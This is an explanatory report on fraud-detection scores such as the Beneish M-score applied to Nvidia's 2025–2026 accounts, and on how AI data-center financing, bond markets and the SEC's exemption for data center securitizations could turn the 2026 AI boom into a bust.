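Beneish and two colleagues later treated a score of –1.78 or higher as a sign of manipulation, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. A company scores –2.48 if its ratios don't change from one year to the next and its profit equals its operating cash flow.

Some of the M-Score's ratios are meant to detect distortions in the accounts, and others to detect pressure on managers. GMT Research's *Beneish's M-Score* puts fast sales growth in the second group, because it gives managers a reason to manipulate profits. An honest company that grows fast therefore gets a worse score. Beneish also expected rising debt and overhead to be warning signs, but both coefficients were negative, so a company that borrows more gets a slightly better score.

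The model uses the bell curve to convert M into a probability of manipulation, and the cut-off of –1.78 corresponds to about 3.8 percent. Beneish set the cut-off that low because an investor loses much more by owning a fraudulent company than by avoiding an honest one. A score above it is a reason to look more closely at a company, but doesn't mean the company is probably cheating.

### How often the score is right

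Beneish's model identified about half of the manipulators before the public learned about them. The Cornell students who distrusted Enron in 1998 used it. In *Earnings Manipulation and Expected Returns*, Beneish, Lee and Nichols (2013) applied it to 17 notorious frauds that came to light after Beneish built it. The model flagged 12 of them in advance, including Enron.

The Beneish model produces many false alarms. In Beneish's original data, a setting that caught 76 percent of manipulators also flagged 17.5 percent of the other companies. *Using Beneish model to detect corporate financial statement fraud in Greece* applied the eight ratios to 25,468 Greek companies for 2011 and 2012, and 33 percent scored above a stricter cut-off of –2.2. We can infer little from this about how many were cheating, because Greece was in a deep recession, which can distort the ratios of honest companies, and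 sales growth of about 32 percent is enough to put an otherwise unchanged company above that cut-off.

How much a flag should worry an investor depends on how common fraud is, and undetected fraud is hard to count. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates it using the 2002 collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen's clients had to hire new auditors, and regulators and journalists examined them more closely. If fraud had been about as common at those clients as at other companies, the extra cases found there show how many frauds normally stay hidden.

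They concluded that only about a third of frauds are normally detected, and that about 10 percent of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a plausible range of 7 to 14 percent. Roughly 7 in every 100 large companies would then be committing undetected fraud. The true figure could be higher, since the new auditors may have missed some frauds. But the evidence comes from around the time of Enron, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may have reduced fraud since then.

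At that base rate, the M-score would catch about 8 of the 10 fraudulent companies in every 100 and falsely flag about 16 of the 90 honest ones, so only a third of the flagged companies would be fraudulent. Even a third is too high, because securities fraud includes lies that don't affect the accounts. If 1 company in 100 manipulated its earnings, about 4 percent of the flagged companies would be manipulators.

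Dechow, Ge, Larson and Sloan (2011) built a similar test, the F-score, in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, using companies the SEC had accused of misstating their accounts. The simplest version uses seven measures, including changes in receivables and inventory, accruals, and whether the company has recently sold shares or bonds. A score of 1 means the risk of a misstatement is average, and Enron scored about 2.8 for 2000. With a cut-off of 1, the F-score catches roughly two-thirds of misstatements but also flags more than a third of other companies. Growth also raises the score, because a company that doubles its sales normally has more receivables and inventory.

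### Nvidia's M-score

Nvidia's latest annual report, its *Form 10-K* (2026), covers the year to January 25, 2026. Revenue rose from $130.5 billion to $215.9 billion, and receivables from $23.1 billion to $38.5 billion. Profit was $120.1 billion and operating cash flow was $102.7 billion.

| Ratio | Nvidia's value | Effect on the score, compared with an unchanged company |
|---|---|---|
| Days' sales in receivables | 1.01 | +0.01 |
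| Gross margin | 1.06 | +0.03 |
| Asset quality | 1.52 | +0.21 |
| Sales growth | 1.65 | +0.58 |
| Depreciation | 1.06 | +0.01 |
| Overhead | 0.79 | +0.04 |
| Leverage | 0.81 | +0.06 |
| Accruals | 0.084 | +0.39 |
| **M-score** | | **–2.48 + 1.33 = –1.15** |

Nvidia's score is well above the cut-off of –1.78, which corresponds to a probability of manipulation of about 12 percent under the model. Sales growth is the largest single reason. Sales growth of 65 percent alone raises a company's score from –2.48 to –1.90, and growth of about 79 percent is enough to cross the cut-off. Nvidia's sales had grown 114 percent the year before, which alone would have produced a score of –1.46.

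Growth does not explain the whole result, because with flat sales and its other ratios unchanged, Nvidia would score –1.74, still slightly above the threshold. But much of the accruals figure also comes from growth. Nvidia's profit exceeded its operating cash flow by $17.3 billion, while its receivables and inventory together rose by $26.7 billion. Its asset quality ratio rose mainly because it bought shares in private companies and added goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a business above the value of its identifiable assets. Private shares are hard to value, so this part of the warning is fair.

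The receivables ratio, the one most directly connected with invented sales, barely moved, because Nvidia collected its bills about as quickly as it had the year before. On the annual figures, Nvidia's M-score mostly reflects the fact that the company grew very fast and bought a lot of assets.

### The $610 billion accusation

Shanaka Anslem Perera, who runs a pet company in Sri Lanka, published the Substack post in November 2025, after Nvidia reported $57.0 billion of revenue for the quarter to October 26. Perera pointed to a 32 percent rise in Nvidia's inventory in one quarter and argued that chips were piling up unsold or that customers were accepting chips they could not pay for.

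Nvidia sent analysts a seven-page memo replying to Perera and to Michael Burry, who had criticized its share buybacks, its use of shares to pay employees, and its customers' depreciation. The newsletter writer Ed Zitron, in *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, reproduced much of it. The memo made four main points:

- **Enron.** Nvidia does not "use Special Purpose Entities to hide debt and inflate revenue". It had given one guarantee, worth at most $860 million, with $470 million held in escrow against it.
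- **WorldCom.** Nobody had accused Nvidia of recording running costs as assets.
- **Lucent.** Nvidia did not rely on lending to customers to increase its sales. Its DSO was 53 days, down from 54 in the previous quarter.
- **Inventory.** Companies build up stock before a new product launch, and Nvidia's stock included raw materials and half-finished chips.

Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, agreed that Nvidia was nothing like Enron. Perera's post cited statements about Nvidia by the distributor Arrow Electronics that Zitron could not find in Arrow's results, filing or earnings call. The post also wrongly claimed that Nvidia's inventory had fallen 18 percent in a 2022 quarter, when it had risen. TechSpot (2025) reported that the strategist George Pearkes had also attacked the post at length and accused Perera of generating it with AI.

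The $610 billion could not have been false revenue at Nvidia, because the company had reported only about $366 billion of revenue from early 2022 to October 2025. Perera's title described a circular financing scheme across the AI industry. Adding up the announced value of deals between companies doesn't show that any sale was false.

Perera's inventory figure was correct. Inventory rose 32 percent, from $15.0 billion to $19.8 billion, while sales rose 22 percent in the same quarter. Game Industry Library (2025) summarizes the filing, which shows increases in raw materials, unfinished goods and finished goods. That mixture supports Nvidia's explanation better than a stockpile of finished chips would have.

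Other critics were more careful. Zitron objected that the memo's promise to record a sale only after "deeming collectability probable" didn't show how often customers failed to pay. He also saw some resemblance to Lucent's loans. Jim Chanos worried that Nvidia was funding unprofitable customers, which doesn't require false accounts. Burry answered the memo with "I stand by my analysis", but that analysis was mostly about buybacks, pay and how long chips last, not invented sales.

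### The same figures a year later

The memo was right about DSO when Nvidia wrote it. The table updates the figures using Nvidia's filings. *엔비디아 3분기 실적 1,158억 달러, 외상은 왜 더 빨리 늘었나* (Lee, 2026), a Korean analysis of Nvidia's cash, is the source for the October 2026 balance sheet. Days of inventory is inventory divided by the cost of sales, multiplied by 91 days.

| Quarter ending | October 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
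|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $57.0 billion | $68.1 billion | $96.2 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Receivables | $33.4 billion | $38.5 billion | $63.1 billion | $81.0 billion |
| DSO | 53 days | 51 days | 60 days | 64 days |
| Inventory | $19.8 billion | $21.4 billion | $31.6 billion | $39.7 billion |
| Days of inventory | 119 | 114 | 119 | 124 |
| Profit | $31.9 billion | $43.0 billion | $59.7 billion | $65.3 billion |
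| Operating cash flow | $23.8 billion | $36.2 billion | $24.1 billion | $48.3 billion |
| Cash flow as a share of profit | 74% | 84% | 40% | 74% |

Inventory doubled over the year, but so did sales, and days of inventory hardly changed. Perera's argument that unsold chips were accumulating has therefore not held up.

Receivables look less reassuring. They grew 143 percent over the year while revenue grew 103 percent, and DSO has risen by 13 days since January 2026. If customers had kept paying as quickly as in October 2025, they would have owed Nvidia about $67 billion a year later instead of $81 billion. According to Lee, Nvidia attributed the increase to the timing of shipments of its new Rubin chips and to longer payment terms in large contracts with customers that have strong credit ratings.

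Both reasons are plausible and legitimate causes of a higher DSO. A large cloud company that takes 90 days to pay is a safer debtor than a startup with 30-day terms. But longer terms can also bring sales forward, because a customer that needn't pay until next year may order sooner. The published figures don't separate the two effects. The strongest evidence will be whether customers pay these bills on time.

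Nvidia's weakest quarter for cash ended in July 2026. Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia's Blockbuster Quarter Has One Ugly Loose End*, connected a $27 billion drop in free cash flow with longer payment terms and large commitments to suppliers. Nvidia reported profit of $118.0 billion and operating cash flow of $74.4 billion for the first half of its financial year. The profit included $23.7 billion in gains on shares, which brought in no cash. Increases in receivables and inventory tied up another $24.6 billion and $10.2 billion, while unpaid bills to suppliers and other items offset part of the total.

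Cash flow then recovered in the October quarter, though profit exceeded it by $17.0 billion. Receivables rose by $17.9 billion that quarter, enough to account for the whole gap. Invented sales would produce the same pattern for a while, but so would giving reliable customers more time to pay. Nvidia is still collecting tens of billions of dollars in cash every quarter, which a company relying on invented sales could not do.

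Of the memo's arguments, its defense against the Enron comparison has weakened the most. Nvidia's guarantees have grown from a single one of $860 million to a maximum of $118 billion, most of it for OpenAI's site in Ohio. Nvidia has disclosed the increase, so it does not make the memo false. But analysts can no longer dismiss the comparison with Lucent by saying that Nvidia's support for customers is small.

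### What the tests cannot see

All these tests examine the supplier's accounts, so they can miss problems at its customers. Suppose a neocloud borrows $100 from a private credit fund, buys $100 of chips and pays within 30 days. The chip maker reports a real sale, a low DSO and plenty of cash, and its M-score is no worse than if the buyer had paid from its own profits. The neocloud may be unable to repay the fund, but the chip maker's receivables would not show this.

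A supplier's financial support for a customer can make the supplier's test results look better. If Nvidia lets a lab pay for its chips two years later, receivables rise and the M-score gets worse. If Nvidia instead buys shares in the lab, and the lab uses the money to pay promptly, neither happens. In both cases, Nvidia depends on the lab's survival.

These tests almost entirely miss guarantees. Lee adds Nvidia's $81 billion of receivables to its $118 billion of maximum guarantees and $102 billion of commitments to rent computing and buildings, for a total of about $301 billion. Nvidia has not yet spent most of that, and it could recover much of it or never have to pay. Only the $81 billion counts toward DSO or the receivables ratio in the M-score. Even recording the guarantees as debt would not make the M-score flag Nvidia, because more debt lowers the score.

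Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Estrada that Nvidia's financial support makes it harder to judge how much demand there would be for its chips without that support. A useful test would measure how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from customers that could pay without its help, but Nvidia does not publish that figure. On Nvidia's November 17 earnings call, Colette Kress said the company would be "disciplined and selective in our support".

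Ratios also cannot reveal a secret promise until it affects the accounts. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Names Interim CEO; WSJ Reports SEC Inquiry* (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the SEC has opened an inquiry into Nvidia and may be assessing whether the company's statements misled investors. SEC investigators can demand contracts and emails, which could show whether any customer had a private right to return chips or delay payment.

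## How honestly reported financing can still end in a crash

If enough AI companies owe more than they can pay without new loans, the financing can collapse even if they have all reported their deals correctly. Economists call such a system fragile because a small disappointment can do a lot of damage. Borrowers who cannot refinance have to sell assets or stop building, which hurts their suppliers and lenders.

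### Minsky's three kinds of borrower

Hyman Minsky, an American economist who studied financial crises, sorted borrowers by how their income compares with what they owe. A hedge borrower can pay the interest and repay the principal from its income. A speculative borrower can pay the interest but has to refinance some or all of the principal. A Ponzi borrower can't pay the interest, and needs new loans or rising asset prices to survive. Minsky named this last kind after the swindler Charles Ponzi, but it includes honest companies. A developer that borrows to build a data center, for example, has no income to pay interest with until the building opens.

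Suppose three companies each borrow $100 at 8 percent interest and agree to repay it in five yearly installments of about $25. If a company cannot pay an installment in full, its lender lets it add the shortfall to the loan at the same rate.

| Borrower | Cash available each year | What it can pay | What it still owes after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | $28 | Everything | $0 |
| Speculative | $20 | The interest and part of the principal | $30 |
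| Ponzi | $5 | Part of the interest | $118 |

Minsky argued that long periods of success make an economy more fragile, because borrowers who take more risk do well, lenders relax their terms, and more companies come to depend on refinancing. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) thought this account would be especially relevant to AI if companies borrowed more to pay for their spending or circular funding grew, both of which have happened.

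Some data center borrowers have little cash to spare after debt payments. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, cites Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the venture that owns Meta's Hyperion campus will have $1.12 of cash for every $1 due on its debt. That makes it a hedge borrower, but an 11 percent fall in income would eliminate the margin. A thin margin is less worrying when a financially strong tenant has agreed to a fixed rent, so the main danger comes when Meta decides whether to renew its lease.

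The neocloud CoreWeave has a different problem because one of its loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it, according to Schmedders. In the example above, if the hedge borrower's customer leaves after three years, that borrower still owes about $45. If renting out its aging chips then brings in only $14 a year, it will be $22 short over the last two years. CoreWeave has to find new customers or refinance before the loan ends, and Microsoft alone supplied about two-thirds of its 2025 revenue.

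### Bonds that lose value without a default

Suppose a large technology company rents two data centers from separate SPVs and also rents computing power from a neocloud. The technology company, the two SPVs and the neocloud have each sold a ten-year $100 bond that pays $6 a year. Investors want a 6 percent return, so each bond trades at $100.

The technology company then announces that it will halve its spending on new computing from next year. It keeps paying all its bills, and so do the others. But investors now think the company is less likely to renew its leases or its contract with the neocloud, so they want a higher return for holding any of the four bonds.

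| Bond issued by | Return investors now want | New price |
|---|---|---|
| Technology company | 6.5% | $96 |
| Owner of the first data center | 8% | $87 |
| Owner of the second data center | 8% | $87 |
| Neocloud | 11% | $71 |
| **All four** | | **$340, down from $400** |

A fund that bought all four bonds to spread its risk has lost 15 percent, although no borrower has missed a payment. If it can hold the bonds for ten years and the borrowers all pay, it will get all its money back. But if its clients withdraw their money, it may have to sell at the lower prices, which would push prices down further.

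The higher returns can also cause real defaults later. Suppose the neocloud has $9 a year available for interest and must refinance a $100 bond when it matures. It could easily pay $6 a year but cannot pay $11, so it has become a Ponzi borrower even though it has lost no customers.

Rating outlooks have already moved together in this way. Meta has a second data center venture, in El Paso, Texas, whose vehicle raised about $12.5 billion by selling bonds. Funds run by BlackRock, rather than Blue Owl, own 80 percent of that venture. Schmedders reports that when Standard & Poor's changed its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for both vehicles. The bonds of both ventures depend on Meta as the tenant.

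### Why companies might overbuild

Companies can build too much even if each behaves sensibly. Suppose two AI companies will divide a market worth $100 in proportion to what they spend on computing. If both spend $15, each gets $50 and keeps $35. If one spends $25 instead, it gets $62.50 and keeps $37.50, while its rival keeps only $22.50. The rival does better by matching it, and then each gets $50 and keeps $25. Together they have spent $20 more without making the market any bigger, and neither can gain by cutting back alone.

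*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models the AI boom as a more complicated race of this kind, in which a few winners take most of the market. The model's values are based on company accounts and disclosed deals. In the paper's cautious baseline, AI companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for the economy as a whole, or about three times as much if demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract less additional use.

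In the model, companies also borrow and take stakes in one another so that they can build early. This makes a bust more likely, and busts are deeper after larger booms. If revenue disappoints, indebted companies have to sell specialized equipment when the other companies that might have bought it are also selling, so prices fall sharply. The economists also traced the financial links between AI companies and found that one company's failure could spread to others, especially if a few companies dominate the network.

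The result ranges from 1.5 to three, depending on assumptions about demand. The waste would be smaller if several AI companies could earn good profits side by side, or if cheaper computing created many new uses. But the model helps explain why a company might keep building while its managers worry about overcapacity. Central Banking's *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust* reports that one author, Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, compared the boom with the US canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom.

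Forced sales could do more lasting damage than they did in telecom. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) points out that after the 2001 bust new companies could buy long-lived networks cheaply, whereas AI chips may wear out or become obsolete before demand catches up. This argument is weaker for buildings and power connections, which last much longer than chips.

### What statistical tests for bubbles find

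Researchers have tried to detect a bubble directly from share prices. Most of their tests look for explosive growth, in which a price rises faster the higher it gets. A simple version estimates how today's price depends on yesterday's:

Today's price = constant + δ × yesterday's price + random change

If δ (delta) is 1, the price wanders with no tendency to speed up. If δ is 1.02 and the constant is zero, a $100 share should rise by $2 on average, and a $200 share by $4. A δ reliably above 1 suggests investors may be buying because the price is rising.

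Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, adapted this test for shares whose daily swings grow and shrink over time, because an older version can falsely detect explosive growth when swings are large. They applied it to daily prices of 12 large technology and chip companies. They counted a signal as the start of a bubble only if it lasted at least two months.

They found bubbles that were still under way in Alphabet, the chip maker TSMC and the memory maker Micron, all beginning in September or October 2025. Nvidia had one from November 2023 to September 2024. They found no sustained bubble in Microsoft, Apple or Amazon, or in the Nasdaq index as a whole between 2020 and 2026. The same method found one in the Nasdaq from April 1995 to September 2000.

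The Nvidia result shows the limits of the test, because the supposed bubble's end date did not signal a crash. Nvidia's shares reached about $147 in November 2024, two months after that date, and the company was worth about $4.5 trillion in March 2026.

Share prices can also rise explosively without a bubble, because a new technology may raise expected profits faster and faster while companies adopt it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated stock markets with a technology boom but no bubble. A standard bubble test that should raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time did so in 93 to 100 percent of the simulations, depending on the price measure.

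Chen and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the Nasdaq's rise could be explained by productivity, spending on information technology and patents, and tested only the rest for explosive growth. They still found it from December 1999 to March 2000, but not in the AI rally from 2020 to 2025. Tesla and Apple did show explosive growth when tested individually.

This is weaker evidence against an AI bubble than it seems. A boom can itself raise technology spending, so the adjustment may remove part of the bubble along with the real progress. If companies are building too many data centers, the method counts the excess spending as a justification for high share prices. The researchers acknowledge this problem and say their result does not rule out speculation. Their data also end before the fall in 2026.

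Wang and Chen recommend combining several kinds of evidence, including price tests, estimates of future cash, measures of hype, and calculations of whether spending will pay for itself, but they don't run these tests. They judge from earlier research that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the most risk in private AI labs with very high valuations, apps that make little profit, and speculative data center projects.

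### Can customers pay for all this?

A more direct test compares the revenue data center owners need with what customers are likely to pay. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimated in October that owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects owners to receive at most $3.6 trillion from businesses and consumers who use AI, which would leave them at least $4.9 trillion short.

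Timing explains some of that gap. A data center that opens in 2030 adds its full cost to the sum but earns almost nothing by the deadline. Gartner does not expect owners to earn 12 percent before the end of 2032, but they could eventually do so. Owners can also miss a 12 percent target without losing money. If a $100 data center needs to bring in about $139 over five years to earn 12 percent, one that brings in $115 still makes a small profit before financing costs.

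The forecast also depends on the share of customers' AI spending that reaches data center owners. Hong reports that Gartner puts this share at no more than 30 percent, and the rest goes to companies that sell models, software and services. At 30 percent, $3.6 trillion of data center revenue implies about $12 trillion of AI sales. If owners received 50 percent of that $12 trillion, they would get $6 trillion and the gap would be about $2.5 trillion.

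Anthropic's accounts suggest that AI labs spend more than 30 percent of their revenue on computing. Short-term computing alone cost it 29 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, not counting its long-term contracts. But labs are only part of the market, and a software company that uses a little computing to sell an expensive product would bring the average down.

Anthropic's growth is the best argument that customers will provide the revenue data center owners need, but even its October run rate of $81 billion is only about a twentieth of the yearly average that Gartner says is needed.

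Demand at the cloud companies is strong as well. CFO Dive reported that Google Cloud's revenue in one 2026 quarter was $24.8 billion, up 82 percent from a year earlier. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said demand was still outpacing investment. But some of this revenue comes from Anthropic, in which Google has invested. Alphabet's shares fell about 7 percent after the company raised its spending forecast for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

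If demand disappoints, the adjustment could be larger than the one in telecom. US telecom companies' capital spending peaked in 2000 at a little over 1 percent of GDP. The five hyperscalers expect to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, about 2.5 percent of US GDP, based on an International Monetary Fund GDP estimate of $32.64 trillion quoted by the Software Strategies Blog. The comparison is rough because hyperscalers also build abroad and spend on things other than AI, while the $800 billion figure leaves out neoclouds and independent developers.

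Gartner warns that owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030 if spending continues at its current pace. It expects neoclouds to be more exposed than Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which have other businesses to support them.

### The fall in 2026

Share prices began to fall in June. Chip makers' shares plunged worldwide on June 23, according to ABC News' *Tech stocks are plummeting. Is AI to blame?* (2026). By mid-November, manufacturers, utilities and mining companies that supply the data center boom had lost $4.2 trillion of market value. Kommersant's *FT* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times analysis, gives some of the largest falls:

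| Company | What it supplies | Fall in value since June |
|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar | Gas generators | 44% ($214 billion) |
| Oklo | Nuclear reactors | 49% |
| Comfort Systems | Heating and cooling | About half |
| Corning | Optical fiber | About half |

Data-center-linked stocks lost $4.2 trillion in market value after June, a little under half of the $9.4 trillion they had gained in the previous 12 months, according to EconoTimes' *Data-Center-Linked Stocks Lose $4.2 Trillion in Market Value Since June* (2026). Many long-term shareholders still had large gains, but people who bought in June had lost heavily.

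Minevich (2026) reports in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* that Nvidia lost nearly $2 trillion, more than 30 percent of its value, between its record high on October 6 and mid-November. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, so some of that fall probably reflected Nvidia's own troubles. This makes it poor evidence of how far investors had changed their minds about AI.

Bond prices are a clearer warning sign for weaker borrowers. In October, the annual return on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 passed 16 percent, a level that usually signals distress, even though Nvidia had promised to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell. Minevich cites a Reuters report of a nearly 63 percent chance that CoreWeave would default within five years. Such estimates are often based on market prices, which include extra compensation for risk, so they can overstate the chance of default.

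The bond investor Pimco sold some of its holdings before the worst of the price falls. Its funds bought about $18 billion of Hyperion's debt in 2025 and $10 billion of debt for an Oracle data center in April 2026. By late October they had sold about half of both holdings at a profit, according to Schmedders. Bond prices later fell as borrowers issued huge amounts of new debt. The sales don't show that Pimco expected defaults, since a fund may also sell because it has too much money in a few companies.

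Investment in private AI companies fell from $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $103.3 billion in the third, Minevich reports, and lenders began asking for higher interest and stricter terms. AI shares then rallied at the end of November. Minevich expects a wave of distressed data center projects between 2028 and 2031 but did not think this was a debt crisis.

### Central bank warnings and the optimists' reply

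Central banks had been warning about this for more than a year. In October 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that AI companies' shares looked particularly expensive. The BIS was less concerned at first. In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues judged that the risks to the economy and financial system appeared "moderate", although they thought the boom depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations.

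By June the BIS had become more worried. It warned in its annual report that disappointing returns could cause a sudden withdrawal of financing and "turn the capex boom into a protracted investment bust", Fortune reported. In November the European Central Bank warned that AI debt was tying parts of the financial system together, according to Schmedders. If investors lost confidence, several kinds of investment could lose value at the same time and new projects would struggle to find money.

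Optimists attribute the fall in technology companies' bonds to heavy supply. Morgan Stanley expects companies worldwide to issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. In August, its analysts argued that the volume of new debt was the main cause of the fall and that data centers themselves were doing well. Bonds backed by data centers had held their value much better than technology companies' bonds, as Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC exemption clears path for more data-center asset-backed bonds*.

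The supply argument is reasonable for a company like Meta, which can wait for a better time to borrow. It is less reassuring for a neocloud that has to refinance and must pay the higher rate whatever the cause. The analysts were also writing two months before the return on CoreWeave's bonds passed 16 percent.

### The SEC's letter on data center bonds

US regulators made one kind of data center financing easier that same summer. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress decided that companies that package loans into bonds, called sponsors, should keep some of the risk, and the resulting rule generally requires them to keep at least 5 percent. Lawmakers wanted sponsors to lose money too if the loans went bad, because many had sold risky mortgages to investors without caring whether borrowers could repay.

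On July 23, 2026, the law firm Latham & Watkins asked SEC staff whether this rule covered certain data center bonds. Six days later, the staff agreed that such bonds "are not asset-backed securities", according to The Standard's *US SEC exempts certain data center bonds from key securitization rules*. The rule's definition requires a financial asset that turns into cash within a limited time, as a mortgage does when the borrower repays it. A data center still exists after its owner has repaid the bonds. *The SEC staff agreed data centre securitisation sits outside Dodd-Frank risk retention* (Stan, 2026) finds this reasoning consistent and notes that the staff's letter has no legal force of its own.

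According to the law firm Dechert, the letter applies when the company issuing the bonds owns the data center and pays investors from its operating income. It doesn't cover bonds backed by a mortgage on a data center. The letter also exempts the deals it covers from a rule against certain conflicts of interest, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Secures SEC Relief for Data Center Securitizations*.

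The effect may be small at first, because sponsors typically keep a 30 percent stake, far more than the rule required. But a sponsor that wants to keep less can now do so, and the danger Congress was trying to prevent is the same whether a mortgage or a building backs the bonds. A sponsor with little of its own money in a data center has less reason to worry about whether anyone will rent it in ten years. The SEC's ban on fraud still applies to these bonds, but it does not stop a sponsor from selling a bad investment that it has described honestly.

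Almazora reports that companies issued $15.5 billion of data center asset-backed bonds in 2025, up from $2.4 billion in 2020, and were on course for a record in 2026. The bond sale for Hyperion alone was larger than the 2025 total, at $27 billion.
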